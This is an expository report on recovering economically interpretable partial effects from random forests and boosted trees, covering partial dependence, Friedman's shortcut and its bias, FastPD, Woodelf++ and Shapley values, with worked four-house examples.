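# Partial effects from tree ensembles and whether they can be read economically

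## What a partial effect is and why tree ensembles do not report one

Random forests and gradient-boosted trees predict an outcome, such as a house price or a wage, from a set of predictors. Both are tree ensembles, models that add or average the predictions of many decision trees. They often predict better than the regression models of traditional economics, but they do not produce coefficients, which are the subject of much debate in applied economics. For example, economists read the schooling coefficient in a linear regression of wages as the wage difference associated with one more year of school, holding the other predictors fixed.

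Since 2001, statisticians and economists have developed several ways to obtain a partial effect, a number comparable to a coefficient, from a tree ensemble. Researchers disagree about whether it can be interpreted the way economists interpret a coefficient, partly because they use the same words for different quantities.

### The regression function and its slope

Write $Y$ for the outcome and $X = (X_1, \dots, X_k)$ for the predictors. The regression function, also called the conditional expectation function, gives the average outcome among units that share the predictor values $x$:

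$$m(x) = E(Y \mid X = x)$$

*Conditional Expectation and Projection*, a chapter of Bruce Hansen's econometrics textbook, uses wages as its running example. White men with twelve years of education have an average log wage of 2.84 in Hansen's data, so $m$ is 2.84 for that group. Hansen also proves that $m$ has the smallest expected squared prediction error of all functions of $X$. A forest or boosted model trained to minimise squared error is therefore an estimate of $m$, whether or not its user thinks of it that way.

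The partial effect of a predictor is the change in $m$ when that predictor changes and the other predictors in the model stay fixed. For a continuous predictor it is a derivative, and for a yes-or-no predictor it is a difference:

$$\frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial x_j} \qquad \text{or} \qquad m(x_j = 1, \text{rest}) - m(x_j = 0, \text{rest})$$

Hansen gives two warnings about this definition. First, "fixed" applies only to the predictors in the model. A wage regression on education, experience, race and gender does not hold ability or school quality constant, and adding a predictor changes the partial effect itself. Second, a partial effect is a change in an average. It equals the change for an actual person only if everything outside the model stays constant when the predictor changes.

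### One number or many

In a linear model, $m(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$, the partial effect of $x_1$ is $\beta_1$ for everyone. If the relationship is curved, the partial effect varies from person to person. Hansen fits a curve to the log wages of white men with twelve years of education and gets $2.3 + 0.046\,x - 0.0007\,x^2$, where $x$ is years of work experience. The slope is $0.046 - 0.0014\,x$, so one more year of experience goes with about 3.2% higher wages at ten years and 0.4% at thirty, and the slope turns negative at around thirty-three. A straight line through the same data has a slope of 0.011, which matches the curve's slope only at twenty-five years of experience.

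The coefficient of a linear regression is therefore a less reliable benchmark than it looks. *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (2025) makes the general point that the coefficient equals a constant partial effect if the regression function is linear, and is otherwise naturally understood through a weighted average of the function's varying slopes.

The logit model, which economists use for yes-or-no outcomes, has slopes that vary by construction. It sets the probability of a "yes" to $p = 1/(1 + e^{-x\beta})$, where $x\beta$ is a weighted sum of the predictors, and the partial effect of a continuous predictor is

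$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j} = \beta_j \, p(1 - p)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when $p$ is 0.5, and shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Glasgow (2022), in *Interpreting Discrete Choice Models*, applies the model to data on whether 5,119 women in Uganda had slept under an insecticide-treated bed net the night before. The coefficient on altitude is −0.355 per thousand metres. The partial effect is therefore −0.089 per thousand metres for a woman whose predicted probability is 0.5, and −0.032 for one at 0.9.

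A single coefficient on a yes-or-no predictor can also produce different effects for different people. In Glasgow's example, having heard or seen a malaria education message raises a hypothetical woman's predicted probability of using a net from 0.763 to 0.795 if she is in the poorest fifth of the sample. For an otherwise identical woman in the richest fifth, the probability rises from 0.696 to 0.735.

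A derivative also approximates the effect of one more unit, and the approximation is poor when a unit is a big change. With a logit coefficient of 1, the slope at $x\beta = 1$ is 0.197, but raising $x\beta$ from 1 to 2 increases the probability by only 0.15 because the curve flattens.

Since the effect varies, researchers usually want a summary. Wooldridge, in *Binary Response Models*, a set of lecture slides, distinguishes two. The average partial effect computes the effect at each unit's own predictor values and then averages over the population:

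$$\text{APE}_j = E\!\left[\frac{\partial m(X)}{\partial x_j}\right]$$

The partial effect at the average is a single effect, computed with every predictor set to its mean. In a nonlinear model it can differ from the average partial effect. Take two people with $x\beta$ equal to 0 and 4. Their values of $p(1-p)$ are 0.25 and 0.018, which average to 0.134, while a person midway between them, at 2, has 0.105. Wooldridge and Glasgow both lean towards the average partial effect because the average person may not exist. For example, a pregnancy indicator is 0 or 1 for each person, but its mean may be 0.1. In the bed-net data, both summaries are −0.063 per thousand metres.

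An elasticity expresses the same slope in percentages. It is the percentage change in the expected outcome per one percent change in the predictor:

$$\frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial x_j} \cdot \frac{x_j}{m(x)}$$

For a logit, the elasticity reduces to $(1-p)\,x_j\beta_j$. Glasgow's average elasticity of net use with respect to altitude is about −0.105, so a 1% higher altitude is associated with about a 0.1% lower probability of net use. The general formula divides by $m(x)$, so an error in the predicted level makes the elasticity wrong even when the slope is right.

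### How trees predict, and where the slope goes

All of the above presupposes a formula that one can differentiate. A decision tree has a formula too, but of an awkward kind.

To grow a tree, the algorithm starts with all the observations, tries the available predictors and cut points, and keeps the one split that leaves the two resulting groups most alike inside. For a numerical outcome, "alike" usually means a small squared distance from the group's mean. It then splits each group in the same manner and stops at some limit, for instance a maximum depth. It does not go back to improve an earlier split. The final groups are the tree's leaves, and the prediction for a new observation is the average outcome in the leaf where it lands. With $L$ leaves, where $R_\ell$ is the region of predictor values that belongs to leaf $\ell$ and $c_\ell$ is the average there, the tree is

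$$T(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} c_\ell \, \mathbf{1}(x \in R_\ell)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when $x$ lies in the region and 0 otherwise. Each $x$ lies in exactly one region, so the formula returns the value of the leaf that contains $x$.

A single tree is unstable and predicts rather poorly. A random forest addresses this by averaging many trees. It grows each of $B$ trees on its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the original data, and limits each split to a few randomly chosen predictors, so that the trees differ from one another. Its prediction is the average, $\frac{1}{B}\sum_b T_b(x)$, or the majority vote when the outcome is a category.

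Gradient boosting, as described in *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001), builds its trees in sequence. It starts with a constant prediction (for squared error, the mean outcome), then repeatedly fits a small tree to the current residuals and adds a multiple of that tree to the prediction. For other losses, each new tree fits the direction in which the predictions should move to reduce the loss fastest. *GAM(L)A* (Flachaire, Hacheme and colleagues, 2022) writes the result as a weighted sum of trees, $\sum_b \lambda_b T_b(x)$.

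A made-up forest of three trees shows how this affects slopes. Each tree splits once, on floor area, and predicts a house price in thousands of dollars.

| Floor area (m²) | Tree A, split at 110 | Tree B, split at 120 | Tree C, split at 135 | Forest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 110 | 200 | 210 | 220 | 210 |
| 110 to 120 | 290 | 210 | 220 | 240 |
| 120 to 135 | 290 | 300 | 220 | 270 |
| above 135 | 290 | 300 | 310 | 300 |

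This model predicts higher prices for larger houses, but the derivative of its prediction with respect to floor area is zero at 100, 115, 125 and 150 square metres and does not exist at the three cut points. Adding trees, whether by averaging or boosting, makes the steps lower and narrower but does not produce a slope, because a sum or average of step functions is also a step function. With several predictors, the flat pieces become boxes, and the height of a step in floor area can depend on the house's age or neighbourhood, because a tree may, for example, split on floor area only within the branch for old houses.

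A tree ensemble also has no other parameter that could serve as a partial effect. The numbers inside it are cut points and leaf averages, and none of them is the effect of a variable. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) predict household income from the 2022 US General Social Survey. A single small tree, which four sentences describe completely, explains 28% of the variance in new data. An ensemble of 500 boosted trees, each six splits deep, explains 55%, but describing it takes 32,000 such sentences. An economist who chooses the ensemble for the extra 27 percentage points gives up the coefficient.

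### Breiman's grades

Leo Breiman, the Berkeley statistician who developed random forests, graded methods on this trade-off in *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman 2001). He divided statisticians into two cultures. The first, in which he put 98% of them, assumes a model of how nature produced the data and estimates its parameters. The second treats nature's mechanism as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts well. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

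The A+ was based on test errors. The forest misclassified 3.4% of cases on a letter-recognition task, against 12.4% for a single tree, and 2.9% against 5.9% on breast cancer data. The gain on diabetes data was slight (24.2% against 25.3%). The F reflected the argument that no reader can follow how 100 trees arrive at a vote.

People quote Breiman's F more often than the text around it. He also recommended aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works, and he argued that an algorithmic model can give more reliable information about the relationship between inputs and outputs than a conventional one. The F is for tracing the model's mechanism, which leaves open what one can learn about that relationship by other means. In the same year, Friedman called boosted trees "interpretable" in the abstract of a paper that supplied tools for interpreting them, including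 partial dependence, a curve of the model's average prediction as one predictor varies. The disagreement over whether tree ensembles are interpretable continues. Flachaire and colleagues still count forests and boosting among the black boxes, and prefer models whose partial effects one can get by differentiating the formula.

Judea Pearl, a theorist of causal inference, had taken Breiman's essay to contrast describing data with modelling causes. After rereading it, Pearl concluded on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020) that both cultures describe data, one with interpretable models and one without. A model can therefore be rated A+ for interpretability and still provide no information about causes.

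### Two meanings of "marginal"

Much of the literature says "marginal effect" where this report says "partial effect", but "marginal" has two meanings. To an economist it refers to a derivative, as in marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more of a good. To a statistician it refers to averaging over a marginal distribution, the distribution of some variables without regard to the values of the others. Cook, Modig and Palmer (2024), in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values*, point out that their own measure, the slope of the partial dependence curve, is marginal in both senses. They average the model's predictions over the distribution of the other predictors, and then take the slope. A reader who knows only the statistical meaning may mistake the result for an average prediction, and one who knows only the economic meaning may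 mistake it for a derivative for one individual.

### Four readings of a recovered effect

Suppose a method extracts a figure of 2,000 dollars per square metre of floor area from a tree ensemble. That figure could mean at least four different things, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

A partial effect may be a fact about the fitted model. To compute it, we change a house's floor area and nothing else, record the change in the prediction, and average over many houses. Cook and colleagues compare this to a field experiment with the model as its subject. The average correctly describes the model's behavior even if the model is bad. Breiman complained that conclusions drawn from a linear regression are about the model's mechanism, not nature's, and his complaint also applies to forests.

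The partial effect of interest may be a feature of the population, the partial effect in the true regression function $m$. To estimate it, the ensemble's slope has to be close to that of $m$, and good predictions alone do not guarantee this. For example, a staircase of 100 equal steps can stay within 0.005 of the line $y = x$ from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero at almost every point instead of 1.

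A partial effect may be causal, meaning that adding a square metre to this house would raise its price by 2,000 dollars. Goel (2025), in *Estimator of What*, distinguishes this claim from the population one using the difference in average birth weight between boys and girls. The regression coefficient equals that difference exactly, so functional form is not a problem. The difference is also the causal effect of being male in Sweden, where Goel treats a newborn's sex as random, but not in India, where there is sex-selective abortion and perhaps better care for mothers carrying boys. The calculation is the same in both countries, and a more flexible model would not change the result.

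Or it may be an economic quantity that derives from preferences, such as the responsiveness of demand to price, or willingness to pay, the sum a buyer would give up for one more unit of something. These quantities are easy to misread partly because they are easy to calculate. Glasgow divides the coefficient on the malaria message by the one on altitude and finds that hearing the message is associated with the same change in net use as living 513 metres lower. If price replaced altitude, the same division would give a willingness to pay. The 513 metres doesn't measure how much these women value health advice, and a dollar figure would do so only if the price effect were causal and a theory explained how people's choices reflect what they want.

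## Partial dependence and how it is computed from trees

The usual way to recover the effect of one predictor from a tree ensemble uses the model's predictions rather than its cut points and leaf averages. For example, to estimate the effect of floor area, we set every house in a dataset to 90 square metres, keep the houses' other characteristics as they are, and average the model's predictions. Repeating this for 100 square metres, 110 and so on traces the partial dependence curve from Friedman's boosting paper.

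### Friedman's definition

Write $\hat m$ for the fitted ensemble, $S$ for the predictors of interest (usually one, sometimes two) and $-S$ for all the others. The partial dependence of the model on $S$ is

$$v_S(x_S) = E\big[\hat m(x_S, X_{-S})\big]$$

where the average runs over the distribution of the other predictors in the whole population. With $n$ observations, the estimate is

$$\hat v_S(x_S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat m\big(x_S, X_{-S}^{(i)}\big)$$

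Every observation gets the same $x_S$ and keeps its own values of everything else.

Friedman also considered averaging the predictions only over observations whose actual value is $x_S$, but decided against it. If large houses tend to stand far from the centre, their average prediction is lowered by their distance, much as it would be in a regression that omits distance. Partial dependence avoids this by combining every floor area with the same mix of distances. This makes it more like a regression coefficient than the conditional average is, but it also includes combinations that the data may not contain, such as a mansion in the middle of the old town.

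In two cases a single curve describes the model's use of a predictor completely. If the model is additive, $\hat m = a(x_S) + b(x_{-S})$, the curve is $a$ plus a constant. If it is multiplicative, $\hat m = a(x_S)\,b(x_{-S})$, the curve is $a$ times a constant, so a change in floor area changes every house's predicted price by the same percentage as it changes the curve. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (Liu and Hiabu, 2026) proposes a regression model made of such products, partly for this reason. In other cases the curve averages over observations that respond differently, and one has to draw a separate curve for each observation (an individual conditional expectation curve) to see how much they differ.

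### Four houses

Suppose the data consist of four houses and the model is the sum of two trees, with prices in thousands of euros. Tree 1 predicts 200 if the area is at most 100 m² and 300 otherwise. Tree 2 splits on area first, and then splits houses above 120 m² on distance from the centre. It adds 60 for those at most 5 km away and 0 for all other houses.

| House | Area (m²) | Distance (km) | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Prediction |
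|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 2 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| B | 110 | 3 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| C | 130 | 4 | 300 | 60 | 360 |
| D | 150 | 10 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

An ensemble adds its trees' predictions, so its partial dependence is the sum of the trees' partial dependences, which can be computed separately. When the area of all four houses is set to 90 m², tree 1 gives 200 for each house and tree 2 gives 0, so the average prediction is 200. At 110 m², tree 1 gives 300 and tree 2 still gives 0, so the average is 300.

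At 130 m², tree 1 gives 300 for every house. Tree 2 gives 60 for A, B and C, which are all within 5 km of the centre, and 0 for D. The average premium is $3 \times 60 / 4 = 45$, so the partial dependence is $300 + 45 = 345$. The curve is therefore 200 up to 100 m², 300 up to 120 m² and 345 above that.

The jump of 45 at 120 m² is an average over the four houses. The jump is 60 for three of them and 0 for the fourth, so no individual house has a jump of 45.

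### Friedman's shortcut

Each point on the curve requires a pass over all the data, which Friedman thought could be slow for large datasets. For trees, he gave a shortcut called the weighted traversal, which uses only the tree and the number of training observations that went down each branch. The traversal starts at the top of the tree with a weight of 1. At a split on the predictor of interest, it follows the branch for the chosen value and leaves the weight unchanged. At a split on any other predictor, it follows both branches and multiplies the weight by the fraction of that node's training observations that went each way. The result is the weighted sum of the leaf values it reaches.

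For the same area of 130 m², tree 1 gives 300. Tree 2 splits first on area, so the traversal follows the branch for large houses with a weight of 1. The next split is on distance. Only C and D reached it in training, and one went each way, so the shortcut gives $0.5 \times 60 + 0.5 \times 0 = 30$. The total is 330 instead of 345.

The error arises because the shortcut uses the share of large houses within 5 km of the centre, which is half, rather than the share of all houses, which is three quarters. In this example, 330 is also the plain average of the predictions for C and D, the kind of average that Friedman rejected in his definition of partial dependence.

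The agreement with that average is an accident of how tree 2 is arranged. The tree can be rewritten to split first on distance and then, for houses within 5 km, on area, without changing its prediction for any house. The traversal then counts all four houses at the distance split, weights the near branch by 3/4, and gives the correct answer of 345 for 130 m². However, the shortcut is now wrong for distance. The true partial dependence at 4 km is 305, but the shortcut gives 295 because it counts only A, B and C at the area split. So the shortcut's answer depends on the order of the splits, even when that order does not affect the model's predictions.

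The two shares would agree, apart from sampling noise, if area and distance were independent. Predictors in economic data seldom are, and it is easy to use the shortcut without meaning to. According to the scikit-learn user guide page *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, this widely used Python library uses the shortcut by default when plotting tree models that support it, and the result will probably differ from the brute-force average when predictors are correlated.

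Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, fitted boosted trees to 96 benchmark datasets and compared the average size of the most important main effects and interactions under the shortcut and under an exact calculation. The two differed by more than 30% in 33 of the datasets. The exact formula averaged over only 100 rows was off by that much in just 9, so it did better than the shortcut, even though the shortcut used the full training counts.

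In one of their examples, they predicted whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year and looked at the interaction between age and being a husband or a wife. The exact calculation showed a small positive effect for husbands of prime working age and an effect near zero or slightly negative for wives. The shortcut showed zero for both, which would suggest that age matters equally for the two groups in that range.

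### What FastPD precomputes

The exact algorithm in that comparison was the authors' own, FastPD. It rests on a rearrangement of the formula for a tree. Leaf $\ell$ has the value $c_\ell$ and covers a box of predictor values, so

$$\hat v_S(x_S) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} c_\ell \; \mathbf{1}\big(x_S \text{ fits leaf } \ell\big)\; \hat P\big(X_{-S} \text{ fits leaf } \ell\big)$$

The indicator depends only on the plotted point and the share $\hat P$ depends only on the data, so one can compute the shares once and store them. Brute force instead recomputes both for every combination of point and row.

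FastPD makes one pass through the tree with the data and stores a set of lists at each leaf. Each list holds the observations that would have reached the leaf if the splits on certain predictors did not exist. For the leaf of tree 2 with the value 60, the lists are:

| Splits ignored | Houses that reach the leaf | Share |
|---|---|---|
| none | C | 1/4 |
| area | A, B, C | 3/4 |
| distance | C, D | 1/2 |
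| both | A, B, C, D | 1 |

To get the partial dependence on area at 130 m², the algorithm follows the area splits with the value 130, takes both branches at the distance split, and multiplies the value of each leaf it reaches by the share for "area ignored". This gives $60 \times 3/4 = 45$, the correct value. The only difference from Friedman's traversal is the share, which counts every house whose distance fits, not just the large ones.

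Because the data pass and the evaluation are separate, the running time grows with the number of rows plus the number of points, rather than their product. Liu and colleagues timed the computation of partial dependence on every subset of the predictors for a model with 20 trees and seven predictors. With 1,000 rows used as both the data and the evaluation points, brute force took 217 seconds and FastPD took about 0.2. With 8,000 rows, brute force took almost four hours and FastPD took 1.3 seconds.

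FastPD's result is exact for the fitted model. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from the partial dependence of the true regression function $m$, and prove that FastPD approaches the true partial dependence only if the ensemble approaches $m$ at every point. Correlated predictors add another obstacle, because the data do not determine $m$ for combinations of values that never occur. Liu and colleagues think anyone who wants the true curve should treat FastPD as exploratory and add a debiased estimator.

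FastPD becomes slow when computing every interaction for every row, because the number of subsets doubles with each predictor that a tree uses. Its authors expect that number to be modest in boosted trees, but *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes an XGBoost model for a dataset on superconductors whose trees, six splits deep, used 25 different predictors each on average. A set of 25 predictors has 33 million subsets. A plain partial dependence curve avoids this problem because it needs only single predictors.

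### How Woodelf++ works

*WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) breaks the problem down further, to single paths from the top of a tree to a leaf. It treats each predictor as a switch. When the switch is on, the predictor takes the value being plotted, and when it is off, the predictor keeps its value from the data row. For each leaf and row, a short rule specifies which switches must be on or off for the row to reach that leaf.

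Suppose the plotted values are 130 m² and 4 km. House C reaches the leaf with value 60 in tree 2 whatever the switches are. A and B reach it only if area is on, and D only if distance is on. Each house counts for a quarter of the leaf value, or 15.

With all switches off, the result is the average prediction for the data, which is 290 here. With only area on, it is the partial dependence on area. To get from the first to the second, the algorithm adds the weights of rules that need area and no other switch on, and subtracts the weights of rules that fail once area is on. In tree 2, A and B add 15 each. In tree 1, A reaches the leaf of 300 only with area on, which adds 75, and the leaf of 200 only with area off, which subtracts 50. The total change is $30 + 25 = 55$, so the partial dependence is $290 + 55 = 345$.

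Many rows lead to the same rule, and for a tree of depth $D$ only about $D\,2^D$ rules per path can affect a partial dependence curve, so in practice the algorithm does not go through the rows one at a time for each point. It also computes the curves of all the predictors in one run, by building a small artificial dataset in which row $k$ holds the $k$th plotted value of each predictor.

The table gives the order of the running time for $k$ predictors with $q$ plotted values each, $n$ rows, and $B$ trees. Each tree has depth $D$, $L$ leaves, and at most $F$ different predictors. The scikit-learn column is for the brute-force method.

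| Task | scikit-learn | FastPD | Woodelf++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves for all predictors | $qknBD$ | $B2^DF(n+q)$ | $nBL + qBLD + BL2^DD$ |
| Joint dependence for all pairs | $q^2k^2nBD$ | $B2^DF^2(n+q^2\log k)$ | $q^2k^2\log k + nBL + q^2\log k\,BLD^2 + BL2^DD^2$ |
| All interactions, all rows | not available | $2^FnB$ | $n2^DBL + 4^DBL$ |

A tree of depth $D$ has at most $2^D$ leaves, so for the curves, the term that grows with the number of rows is at least $F$ times smaller for Woodelf++ than for FastPD. For all interactions, the exponent in FastPD is the number of predictors in a tree, while in Woodelf++ it is the depth of the tree, which is usually much smaller.

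Wettenstein and colleagues timed the methods on a fraud detection dataset with 472,432 transactions and 397 predictors, using 100 boosted trees of depth 6 on an ordinary processor.

| Task | scikit-learn | FastPD | Woodelf++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves, 5 points each | 58.5 minutes | 99 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| Curves, 100 points each | 19 hours (estimate) | 99 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
| Joint dependence, 5 points each | 35 days (estimate) | 130 seconds | 19 seconds |
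| All interactions, all rows | not available | 2.9 million years (estimate) | 275 seconds |
| Curves by Friedman's shortcut, 5 points each | 3.3 seconds | not available | 4.6 seconds |

The 2.9 million years is extrapolated from a run with nine predictors, and few economists would want interactions of every order. The first two rows matter more for partial effects. Friedman's shortcut is still the fastest method, but on almost half a million rows it now saves only about ten seconds. On a housing dataset of 16,512 rows it takes 0.03 seconds, while exact curves from Woodelf++ take 1.7 seconds. In 2001 speed was a good reason to accept 330 in place of 345, but savings this small are a weak reason.

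Fast evaluation also makes it practical to compute the curve at every split threshold. This gives the exact curve, because a tree ensemble's prediction changes only at those thresholds. The four-house curve needs only the thresholds 100 and 120. For the transaction amount in the fraud data, 66 thresholds gave the exact curve, whereas 100 evenly spaced points misplaced some of the jumps.

### Main effects and interactions

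Partial dependence on two predictors at once, $v_{12}(x_1, x_2)$, is a surface instead of a curve. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, show how to split a prediction into parts using only such averages. With two predictors, the parts are

$$g_0 = v_0, \qquad g_1 = v_1 - v_0, \qquad g_2 = v_2 - v_0, \qquad g_{12} = v_{12} - v_1 - v_2 + v_0$$

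Here $v_0$ is the average prediction, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the main effects, and $g_{12}$ is the interaction, which is what remains of the prediction after subtracting the other three terms. A partial dependence curve is the average prediction plus one main effect, so it contains no interactions. With more predictors, the same alternating sums give the interactions among three or more of them.

For the houses, the average prediction is 290. The partial dependence on distance is 305 up to 5 km and 275 beyond.

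| House | Prediction | Main effect of area | Main effect of distance | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | −90 | +15 | −15 |
| B | 300 | +10 | +15 | −15 |
| C | 360 | +55 | +15 | 0 |
| D | 300 | +55 | −15 | −30 |

House D shows what the interaction does. Its main effect of area is 55, which includes the average premium for large houses near the centre. D is ten kilometres out and gets no premium, but the main effect of distance removes only 15. The interaction removes another 30.

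This split is a convention. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) requires each interaction to average to zero along each of its predictors and moves the remainder into the main effects, whereas the interactions in the table average −15. The conventions agree when predictors are independent but can differ when they are not, so "the main effect of area" needs a definition before anyone quotes a number for it. Hiabu and colleagues' convention has the advantage that the main effect is the curve people plot.

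How much the curves leave out depends partly on tree depth. Yang and colleagues explain that a tree of depth $d$ can combine at most $d$ predictors on one path. An ensemble of single-split trees therefore has no interactions, and its curves describe it completely. With depth 2, the curves and the surfaces for pairs of predictors are enough. At XGBoost's default depth of 6, the curves can miss a lot.

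Separate partial dependence curves can hide an interaction between two predictors. Friedman gave an example in 2001, a boosted model of the titanium content of 13,317 garnets. Gallium and zirconium were the strongest predictors, but the prediction hardly responded to either one when the other was at its lowest values.

### Shapley values

Many users of tree ensembles report Shapley values instead of curves. The idea comes from Lloyd Shapley's work in the 1950s on how to divide the gains of a coalition among its members. Here the members are the predictors and the gain is the difference between one observation's prediction and the average prediction. Add the predictors one at a time, record how much the partial dependence changes when predictor $j$ joins, and average over all possible orders:

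$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\Big[v_{S \cup \{j\}}(x) - v_S(x)\Big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $k$ predictors, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the predictors in $S$ come before $j$.

Two predictors can be added in two orders. For house D, adding area first raises the value from 290 to 345, a change of 55. Adding it after distance raises the value from 275 to 300, a change of 25. The Shapley value of area is the average of the two changes, 40. The Shapley value of distance is −30, and the two Shapley values sum to 10, the amount by which D's prediction exceeds the average prediction.

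Hiabu and colleagues prove that one can get the same number from the parts:

$$\phi_j = g_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i} g_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{i<l} g_{ijl} + \dots$$

Each predictor gets its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it is part of. For D's area, the total is $55 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-30) = 40$.

A Shapley value for distance compares a house with the average and is in thousands of euros, whereas a partial effect compares the house with itself at a different distance and is in euros per kilometre. House B, at 110 m², has a Shapley value for distance of $15 - 7.5 = 7.5$, but moving it to any other distance would not change its predicted price, because tree 2 uses distance only for houses above 120 m².

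Hiabu and colleagues give an example in which the confusion is worse. The model is $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where both predictors have mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is 0.3. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is zero because the main effect of 0.4 cancels with half of the −0.8 interaction. The partial effect of $x_1$ at that point is $1 + 2x_2 = -0.4$, while the slope of the partial dependence curve is 1. So the zero does not mean that $x_1$ has no effect there, and the curve gives the wrong direction of change for this observation.

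### Two kinds of Shapley values for trees

The values so far are marginal Shapley values, which use partial dependence as the worth of a coalition. Some authors call them interventional. The best-known software for trees, TreeSHAP, has a marginal variant and a faster one called path-dependent. The path-dependent variant replaces each partial dependence with the result of Friedman's weighted traversal, and therefore has the same fault. For house C, whose prediction is 70 above average, the division between area and distance comes out in three ways:

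| Method | Area | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 55 | 15 |
| Path-dependent, tree 2 splits on area first | 47.5 | 22.5 |
| Path-dependent, tree 2 splits on distance first | 60 | 10 |

The last two rows describe models that give identical predictions for every house. Filom and colleagues, who worked at Discover Financial Services, constructed two trees that compute the same function and fit almost equally well at each split. For part of the input space, path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks one predictor first in one tree and second in the other. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. If a lender explained such a model this way, the main factor would depend on the order of the splits.

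Liu and colleagues simulated two predictors with a correlation of 0.3 and compared each method's estimates with the true marginal Shapley values of the fitted model. Averaging over more rows substantially reduced FastPD's error but did not reduce the path-dependent variant's error. FastPD was more accurate even when the predictors were uncorrelated.

Conditional Shapley values respect the correlations in the data by averaging the other predictors only over observations that resemble the one in question. Some defenders of path-dependent values argue that these respect the correlations too, but Filom and colleagues show that they do not estimate the conditional values, however large the dataset. The conditional version can also give a nonzero value to a predictor that the model never uses, because that predictor is correlated with one the model does use. That may be acceptable to someone who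 wants to know what information a variable carries, but it makes the value useless as a description of how the model responds.

The marginal variant of TreeSHAP is correct but slow. Its running time grows with the number of observations explained times the number of rows averaged over, and the Python package shap averages over at most 100 rows. Newer methods avoid this limitation. For models from CatBoost, a boosting library whose trees use the same split at every node of a level, Filom and colleagues derived a formula that needs only the numbers stored in the trees. On a physics dataset with 10 million training rows and 1,000 trees, their program prepared its tables in 51 seconds and then computed marginal Shapley values for 100 observations in 0.07 seconds.

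## Getting a slope from a model made of steps

The partial dependence curve of a tree ensemble is a step function, which makes it awkward to read as a coefficient. In the four-house example, the curve for floor area jumps from 200 to 300 thousand euros at 100 m² and to 345 thousand at 120 m², so its derivative at 95 m² is zero.

The simplest remedy is a finite difference, which compares the curve at two floor areas and divides by the distance between them. Starting from 95 m²:

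| Step (m²) | Rise in the curve (thousand euros) | Rise per m² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 5 |
| 40 | 145 | about 3.6 |

A step of 5 m² or less gives zero again, and a step slightly longer than 5 m² gives nearly 20. On a smooth curve, these quotients would approach a single number as the step shrank, but on a staircase the slope depends on the chosen step length.

### How long the step should be

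An ensemble of hundreds of trees has many small steps instead of two large ones, which makes its slope easier to estimate. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* (2025) estimates gradients from finite differences of a forest's predictions, and argues that averaging many randomised trees smooths the predictions enough to make those gradients stable. But the predictions still change in steps, so the interval for each difference has to span several of them to give a meaningful average slope.

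A long step has a cost too, because the true slope may change along the way. *TrIM* (2024) works out this trade-off for Mondrian forests, a type of random forest that places its splits at random without looking at the outcome. Up to a constant, the expected squared error of the estimated slopes is at most

$$\frac{R_n}{t^2} + L^2 t^{2\beta}$$

Here $t$ is the step, $R_n$ bounds the squared error of the forest's predictions, and $L$ and $\beta$ describe how quickly the true slope can change from point to point. Halving the step quadruples the first term, while lengthening it increases the second.

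The best step shrinks slowly as the dataset grows. With five predictors and $\beta = 1/2$, a thousand times more data makes it a little under half as long. The bound on the squared prediction error falls by a factor of 13, while the bound on the squared slope error falls by a factor of only 2.4. These are upper bounds for one kind of forest, and they don't cover boosted trees. They explain why a forest can predict well with much less data than it needs to estimate slopes accurately.

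*Regression Trees Know Calculus* (2024) avoids choosing a step by taking the slope from the tree's own splits. At each split, the method divides the difference between the average outcomes on the two sides by a length proportional to the node's width, meaning the range of the predictor that the node covers. This works because the midpoints of the two sides are always half a width apart, wherever the cut falls. In tree 1 of the four-house model, the top node covers 80 to 150 m², so the midpoints are 35 m² apart and the slope is $100/35$, or about 2.9 thousand euros per m².

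The estimate represents the whole node only if the slope hardly varies inside it. Each split gives the slope for just one predictor, so the method combines splits from several depths to get slopes for all of them. A shallow tree may leave some predictors without a slope.

### The partial marginal effect

Cook and colleagues, economists in the Federal Reserve System, propose the slope of the partial dependence curve as a general counterpart of the regression coefficient. They call it the partial marginal effect. Their main argument is that it reproduces the coefficient when the model is an ordinary least squares regression. To see why, set predictor $k$ to the value $q$ for every observation and average the predictions:

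$$\hat v_k(q) = q\,\beta_k + \bar x_{-k}\,\beta_{-k}$$

The second term contains the averages of the other predictors and doesn't depend on $q$. The slope is therefore $\beta_k$.

Any counterpart of the coefficient needs this property, but the average partial effect and the partial effect at the average also equal $\beta_k$ in a linear model. All three can differ when the model is curved, so the proof doesn't show which one an economist should prefer for a forest.

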